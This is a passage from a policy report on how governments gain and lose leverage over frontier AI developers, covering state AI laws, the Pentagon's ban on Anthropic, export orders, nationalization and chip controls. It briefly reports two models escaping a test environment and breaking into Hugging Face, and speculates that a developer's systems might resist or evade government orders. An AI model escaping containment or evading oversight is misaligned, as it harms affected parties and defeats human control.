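In return, OpenAI could offer investors ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The foundation held a stake of about 26 percent. It is hard to say how effective the safety terms are, since most of the foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board and would have had to overrule a business they were also running. The terms also depend on continued enforcement. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, but they can no longer withhold the approval it wanted, because they have already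 given it.

This leverage is strong, but officials have it only when a developer needs their consent. Developers also need consent when they merge with a competitor, or apply for planning permission or a grid connection for a new data centre. OpenAI's deadline gave the two states much more leverage than their statutory fines would have, so officials who want something from a developer should prepare their demands before it needs their consent.

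### Proposals and a lawsuit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legal powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

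David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The worry is reasonable, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a small competitor can. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would protect the smallest companies, but not a challenger that had just crossed it. But the waiting period would slow Anthropic too, and it would hurt the leading developer most.

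The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. A bill that is unlikely to pass may still help officials if it leads developers to accept a milder law.

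A group of nonprofits including Public Citizen instead sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. An order to stop would greatly harm the developers, but the nonprofits seem unlikely to get one. Under the state's main unfair-competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may think the legislature should make such a decision.

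### How legal leverage weakens

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model, and developers increasingly use their best models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds it an open question whether the EU's law covers this use. The Act applies to AI systems supplied "for own use in the Union", and the Commission's guidelines mention models used for internal processes. But the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release. A developer that used a model only to build its successor could try to claim these exemptions.

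SB 53 covers internal use, but it missed an important case in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the law and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The likely reason is that the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on injury, death or catastrophic risk. The EU did no better. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026).

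A developer's growth also weakens the penalties. Each time its revenue doubles, a fixed fine of $1 million halves as a share of that revenue. The EU's percentage-based fine rises with revenue, but it is calculated on the previous year's turnover. If revenue has since tripled, the 3 percent maximum amounts to only 1 percent of current revenue.

Legislatures are slow compared with AI development. New York took 22 months to turn the RAISE Act from a bill into a law in force, and OpenAI's compute grew roughly seventeenfold in about that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models later.

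Delay also gives companies time to lobby. The New York legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In between, the bill lost its annual independent audit and its ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California's legislators also removed an audit requirement from SB 53, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes as weakened by industry lobbying.

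Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. The threat was not very believable, because leaving would have meant giving up one of the world's largest markets. Moving an office out of California would cost much less, but the developer would still be subject to rules that apply to its sales there.

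### What a law can do that a supplier cannot

Despite these weaknesses, a law binds every developer in the market at once. A developer can leave a cloud company that demands safety tests for a less demanding competitor, but if a state demands them, the developer's rivals have to do them too, so it loses little ground by complying. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that developers may follow the strictest common standard everywhere rather than maintain a different one for each state, in which case three states could set the rules for most of the country.

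This may explain why some developers now want more law. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). MultiState reports that OpenAI also supports the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI may simply prefer mild rules to a harsher federal law, but a company that sincerely wanted to be more careful would also want its competitors to face the same rules.

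Enforcing a law also depends less on one person's courage. A regulator enforcing a statute is following the legislature's instructions and, unlike a cloud company cutting off a customer, loses no revenue. Officials can still hesitate. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer billions, but it has 36 people to evaluate the models and has so far preferred talking to developers over fining them.

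## Procurement bans, export orders and nationalization

New AI laws have taken a year or more to come into force, but in 2026 the US federal government twice took only days to act against Anthropic, using laws that Congress had passed to address other dangers. In February it barred the company from government work after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June it restricted access to two of the company's models. The ban did not change Anthropic's position and is still in the courts, while the June order ended after 18 days.

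### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use always prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

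In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

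On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

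The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A memorandum of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

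Two civilian agencies obeyed on the day of Trump's post by cutting off access to Claude, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about how the ban would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled all three unlawful on 27 August.

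Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The government had at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but it dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access models it had already delivered. Lin also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to exclude Anthropic from other agencies, or to forbid contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. In her view the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism of the government, and the Fifth by giving the company no hearing beforehand. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

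The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It heard the case on 19 May and upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

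The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly. Its definition includes the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad intent. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On this reading, a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply chain risk.

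The majority also thought that AI's unpredictability made the Pentagon's worry reasonable. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify using the law, the Pentagon could use it against any developer it has a dispute with.

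The two courts disagreed about the facts of the free speech question. The Washington judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, which she thought Congress had aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

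Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. The government has appealed Lin's March order, and that appeal was on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the case before it.

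On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supports the request and says the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

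### What the ban cost each side

The $200 million agreement gave the Pentagon little leverage. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in November. The share was larger in February, when the company's revenue was lower. It is also unclear whether Anthropic lost the money. Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but the government's lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

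The boycott was much more dangerous to Anthropic, which estimated that, if it stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. But the boycott had the weakest legal basis and lasted only 27 days. In the bargaining formula, the boycott had a large threatened loss (D) but a low chance of surviving in court (p), while the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems had a small D and a high p.

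Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiation, but it gave up nothing more after Hegseth's ultimatum. One reason is that the remaining limits mattered a great deal to the company. It told the Pentagon that removing them would erode the purpose its founders had created it for, so conceding may have been worse for it than the expected punishment.

Anthropic may also have had little to gain by giving in. The government later argued that, whatever the contract said, the company might secretly alter future versions of Claude to suit its own moral views. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the ban by accepting the Pentagon's terms. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target believes that complying will prevent the punishment. A holder of leverage should therefore say exactly what would end the dispute and keep to it.

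Hegseth and Trump also weakened their own case by what they wrote. Lin used their posts about Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics as evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because it saw a disagreement about a contract term. Officials who want an emergency order to survive should keep it tied to a specific risk, put their reasons on record before they announce it, and leave the company's opinions out of it. (The section on misuse returns to the fact that the government was pressing for fewer safeguards.)

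Removing Claude was also a problem for the Pentagon, because it had relied on the model. Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days ran out around 1 September, and on 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He said that some soldiers liked the replacements better. In October the technology chief of Palantir, a contractor whose military software had used Claude, said the Pentagon had replaced it with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying that the switch had gone well. One unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but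 blamed the missing features of the Pentagon's platform more than its models.

The government never completely cut ties with Anthropic. In April, while it was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they could work together on the Mythos model. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using the model.

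### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to suspend access to them. The department acted because of a suspected weakness in the models, which Amazon's cloud division had reportedly told the government about. Commerce allowed a partial release on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named commitments that Anthropic had made.

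This was a new use of export controls, a long-standing power. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). Export controls usually cover goods (such as advanced chips), software or technical knowledge that leaves the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

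An export order can restrict a developer's work inside the United States as well as its foreign sales, because American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there as an export to that person's country. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so an order could stop part of a company's staff from working on the company's own models. It could also force the company to check the nationality of every customer, which is hard to do quickly for a service with millions of users. Export law may therefore apply to a developer's internal use of a model, which the European and Californian laws cover only in part.

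The June order was also hard to fight in court because it lasted so briefly. Lin acted quickly in the Pentagon case, but still suspended the government's measures only 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that speed, a company that sued on the day of the export order would have won relief on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the order. The main export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or gone beyond what Congress allowed.

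Anthropic might have a reasonable argument, because Commerce's older guidance on cloud computing suggested that a company does not export software merely by letting foreigners use it on the company's own servers. Most customers use Claude this way. No court settled the question in June, so neither the next developer to receive such an order nor the officials who send it will know whether it is lawful.

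An order that stopped all sales at a developer with Anthropic's November revenue of $81 billion a year would cost the developer about $220 million a day. The actual order covered only two models and came when Anthropic was smaller, so the company certainly lost less. But even a fraction of that sum is large compared with the $1 million fines in California and New York.

The Commerce Department got undertakings from Anthropic in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon got nothing in nine months. The export order hurt more customers at once, and Anthropic could end it by satisfying the government that its models were safe. A company that markets itself on safety would also find that easier to concede than its limits on surveillance and weapons. One case of each kind isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

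### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order that it is capable of carrying out, and to fill that order before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which might include telling a cloud company which developer should get its chips. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and prison is the stronger deterrent for executives.

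The Act also lets officials demand information from companies about their industrial capacity. President Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he ordered developers to report very large training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump himself used the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

It is less clear that Hegseth could have used the Act to get Claude without restrictions. Commerce's rules generally let a company reject a compulsory order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms, and that a model fit for autonomous weapons was a product it did not supply. The government could have replied that the limits were only written terms, so it was asking for the same product. Commerce can also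 override these grounds for refusal. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, and no judge heard these arguments.

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and each renewal gives legislators a chance to say whether it covers AI models and on what terms. It would be much better to settle this before an emergency than during one.

### The limit on seizure

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. The leading case on what a president can do without such a power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman, who feared a shortage of weapons for the war in Korea, ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither the Constitution nor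 any act of Congress gave him the power to seize the mills.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the main one. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered giving the president a power of seizure when it wrote the main law on major strikes in 1947, and had decided against it.

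A president who sent officials to take over OpenAI without a statute would probably lose in court for the same reason. But some seizure powers remain. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods, though the government must pay fair compensation. The law covers plants, mines and other facilities that produce "articles or materials", and the courts would have to decide whether a data centre or a trained model fits those words.

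*Youngstown* gives developers much less protection when the government stops buying from them, because a president has wide freedom to decide what the government uses but needs authorization from Congress to take a company's property. Anthropic argued that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling every agency to stop using Claude. Lin rejected this argument because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked the constitutional authority. It was the only argument on which Anthropic lost outright, and she ruled against the agencies on other grounds.

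Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. At the valuation of its November share sale, Anthropic would cost about $1.3 trillion. Congress would have to provide that money unless the company's value had already collapsed. If the government had deliberately caused the collapse, it could expect a lawsuit over the difference in value.

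### Forms of state control

Full ownership is only the most extreme of several arrangements, and the United States has used all of them in other industries.

| Form | American example | What the government gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance access | Federal testing agreements with five AI developers | A look at models before release | Developers can withdraw |
| Compulsory orders | General Motors ventilators, 2020 | Priority over other customers | Disputes over terms |
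| Special share | US Steel, 2025 | A veto over certain decisions | The government needs something to offer in return |
| Minority stake | Intel, 2025 | A share of the company's value, and sometimes votes | Price |
| Temporary control | Railways, 1917–1920 | Direction of the business, while the owners keep their property | Needs a statute and compensation |
| Full ownership | Nuclear materials and their production, from 1946 | Complete control | Compensation, and keeping the staff |

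The US Steel case worked much like OpenAI's restructuring. The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed the federal government's approval to buy US Steel, and the government asked for a special share in return. That share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A developer that needs approval for a merger could face a similar request.

Buying a stake in a developer is harder. The government got about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained little say over what Intel does. The same share of Anthropic would cost about $130 billion. A veto over a developer's safety decisions would give officials more influence over those decisions than ordinary shares would, and it would cost less.

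These arrangements can also build on one another. The Cairo Review, for example, predicts that companies will stay privately owned while the state increasingly directs them. The government might then end up controlling most of a company's important decisions without having bought the company, and without Congress having voted on whether the government should have that control.

### The arguments over nationalization

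Supporters of a government takeover base their case on the technology's dangers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, because he thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not control technology of such military importance. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

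A second argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth made this argument when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. People who want more caution can make it too, and some add that a single national project could slow down for safety tests without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it.

Opponents worry most about concentrated power. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that merging the leading American efforts would remove the checks that competing companies place on each other. A merger might also speed up the race with China by signalling that the United States sought a decisive lead. They were unsure of the effect on security, since a single project might be better protected but would also be a more attractive target.

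The Pentagon dispute supports the worry about power. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's demand, explain its refusal to the public and take him to court, and employees of its competitors and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it. The director of a state laboratory who refused the same demand would probably be fired quickly. Lin also found that officials had punished a company for criticizing them, which is a reason to doubt that this government, or any other with the same powers, would always use a nationalized laboratory for the public's benefit.

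Nationalization also faces practical objections. Researchers can resign, and those who left for a foreign competitor would take their knowledge with them. A takeover would disrupt a company's work for months while its foreign rivals kept advancing. Officials would also have to run an organization whose work few of them understand.

Supporters of nationalization are right that some decisions about very dangerous systems should not be left to a company alone, but the government can make those decisions without owning the developer. A statute that let officials inspect models, block a particular training run and take temporary control in a defined emergency would address most of the security concerns behind nationalization. If Congress also set an expiry date for those powers and gave courts a quick way to review them, someone outside the project could still object. The two best-known federal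 proposals of autumn 2026, Amodei's plan and the bill by Sanders and Casar, also stop short of ownership.

### Why the state's leverage may outlast the rest

A developer with enough money can do without cloud companies and investors, but it can't buy a substitute for its government's consent, and it would find it much harder to move to another country. Its data centres are hard to move and need constant power, and its staff have homes, families and, in many cases, visas. Officials can use ordinary police powers and court orders to reach the data centres, their power supply and the staff.

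Moving abroad would take years. The developer would need another country with enough electricity and chips and a friendly government, and the American government could use export controls to stop it from taking its chips or models. The new country's government would have the same power over it. A developer with data centres in several countries is somewhat harder to control, since it might keep copies of its models where American officials can't seize them, but each of those countries gains some leverage over it.

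The US government can also act through the cloud companies, chip designers and banks that a frontier developer uses. Most of them are American, so the government can order them to stop serving the developer even if they want to continue. A supplier's leverage may therefore still be useful to the government after the supplier has become too dependent on the developer to threaten it.

This power is most likely to fail if the government comes to depend on one developer. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move away from a model it had used for roughly two years, even though it had other suppliers ready. If tax collection, air defence and the drafting of laws all ran on one developer's systems, a ban could hurt the government more than the company. In the formula, the government's cost (C) would then exceed the developer's expected loss, and the threat of a ban would give the government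 no leverage.

Holding a copy of the model would help the Pentagon only for a while. Anthropic could not alter or switch off the versions of Claude it had delivered, so the Pentagon was never at risk of suddenly losing them. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". The military needs new versions from the developer, and the faster AI improves, the sooner an old copy becomes a handicap. Michael's answer is to use several suppliers, which works unless they all refuse the same demand or one of them gets far ahead.

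Losing key staff would weaken a takeover more than it would weaken a ban. A government can enforce a ban without the staff's cooperation, but after a takeover it needs skilled people to continue the company's research. It could offer researchers high salaries or restrict them from working abroad, but it could hardly make them do good work. A small group of employees therefore has considerable influence over whether nationalization is worth attempting, at least until AI can do their research.

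A developer might become too capable for officials to control. Its systems might find legal and political ways to delay an order, or protect its computers from government investigators. Officials might not know that this was about to happen, because the developer's most capable model may be unreleased. They would then be relying largely on the developer's information, and perhaps on its models' advice, to decide whether to act.

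## Control of the chip supply

Every frontier developer gets its chips from the same few factories, most of them outside the United States. Several smaller countries therefore have potential leverage over American developers, but so far the American government has used chips as leverage more than anyone else, mostly against China. Cutting off a developer's chip supply works more slowly than the 2026 orders against Anthropic did, because the developer can keep running the chips it already has.

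### From lithography machine to rack

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical, countable and made by only a few companies. But the same researchers warn that controls encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and that better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

The supply chain begins in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to *AI chip supply chain*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. Each machine costs about $200 million, and ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to export it.

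TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make nearly all the world's AI chips. It prints the circuits on silicon wafers, cuts the wafers into pieces called dies, and mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast enough to keep them supplied with data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips and order them from TSMC, and other companies build them into servers and racks.

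Packaging, which mounts the processor and memory together, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the scarcest parts of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 those four designers took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced circuits. TSMC could make more AI dies by making fewer phone chips, but there is little packaging or memory capacity to divert from other products.

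| Stage | Who could refuse | Government behind it | When new chips would run short | Developers' way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Years, or sooner if ASML stopped servicing its machines | None at present |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Months | Samsung and Intel, for a small part |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Months | The other two makers, if they have capacity |
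| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | When deliveries stop | A rival's design |

Nvidia is easier to replace than its suppliers are. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Nvidia would also find it hard to refuse Anthropic or OpenAI alone, because both mostly rent. It would have to persuade its largest customers, the cloud companies, not to rent Nvidia chips to them. (The next section covers developers' leases and their own chip designs.)

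Huawei's experience suggests that a refusal by TSMC to make an AI developer's chips could set the developer back for years. In 2020 a new American rule forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent the following year. Huawei did not release a phone with a comparable Chinese-made processor until August 2023, about three years after losing TSMC. A frontier developer with no domestic chip factory to turn to might need longer.

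### Why a refusal works slowly

Suppose a developer has 20 percent of the compute used by all frontier developers, and every supplier refuses to provide it with any more. Anthropic had about 19 percent of the five leading developers' total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The developer keeps its existing chips while its competitors' fleets double every nine months. After nine months they have grown from 80 units to 160, and the developer's share is

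20 / (20 + 160) = 11 percent.

After eighteen months its competitors have 320 units, and its share is 6 percent.

The nine-month doubling comes from Epoch AI's figures for the computing power that chip makers add each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If these additions keep growing at that pace, the world's total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Frontier developers' compute has recently grown faster. If the competitors quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, the developer's share would fall to 8 percent after nine months and 3 percent after eighteen.

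A developer that couldn't get more chips would still make progress. If better software let everyone do three times as much each year with the same chips, the developer's models could keep improving quickly. However, its competitors would have both the better software and more chips, and the developer would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better software.

A developer cut off from new chips could also move the chips that serve its customers to research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. A developer with that split could double its research compute by turning away every customer, which would make up for nine months without new chips. It would lose its revenue, but it might consider that worthwhile if it thought it was close to decisive capability.

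A refusal of new chips is therefore most useful against a developer that still has years of work ahead. After six months, the developer in the example would have nearly 14 percent of frontier compute, which might be enough to finish a model it was already training. To stop that model, someone would have to switch off chips the developer is already using. (A later section covers controls built into the chips themselves.)

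### American controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has often changed how strict the restrictions are. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The US government attached conditions to its approval of Nvidia chip sales to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a company can sell China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells in the United States, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that the government also takes up to 25 percent of the revenue.

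Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If each is as powerful as an H100, the approved chips have about half the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But few had arrived by July, when a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. This may be partly because Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025.

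Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence or may lose access to future chips.

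The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Commerce thinks chips sent there are likely to reach China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

Chip smuggling is hard to police even when officials have a suspect. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce had not. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules.

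### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

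The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. In November 2026 a group of American senators cited estimates that Chinese models trail by six to nine months. Rented foreign chips, efficient training methods and the ease of learning from American models' answers may each explain part of this. The lag is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if developers there could buy all the chips they wanted.

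Chinese chip makers are unlikely to fill the gap soon, mainly because they lack high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

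The software for Chinese chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls it bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

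Critics of the controls argue that refusing to sell to China speeds this up. Chinese experts say so in the state-owned Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). They have an interest in discouraging the controls, but they are probably right that a developer who can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to fix Huawei's software. But selling has a large downside too. Chinese companies have asked for about three million H200s. That many in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

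### Chips in exchange for conditions

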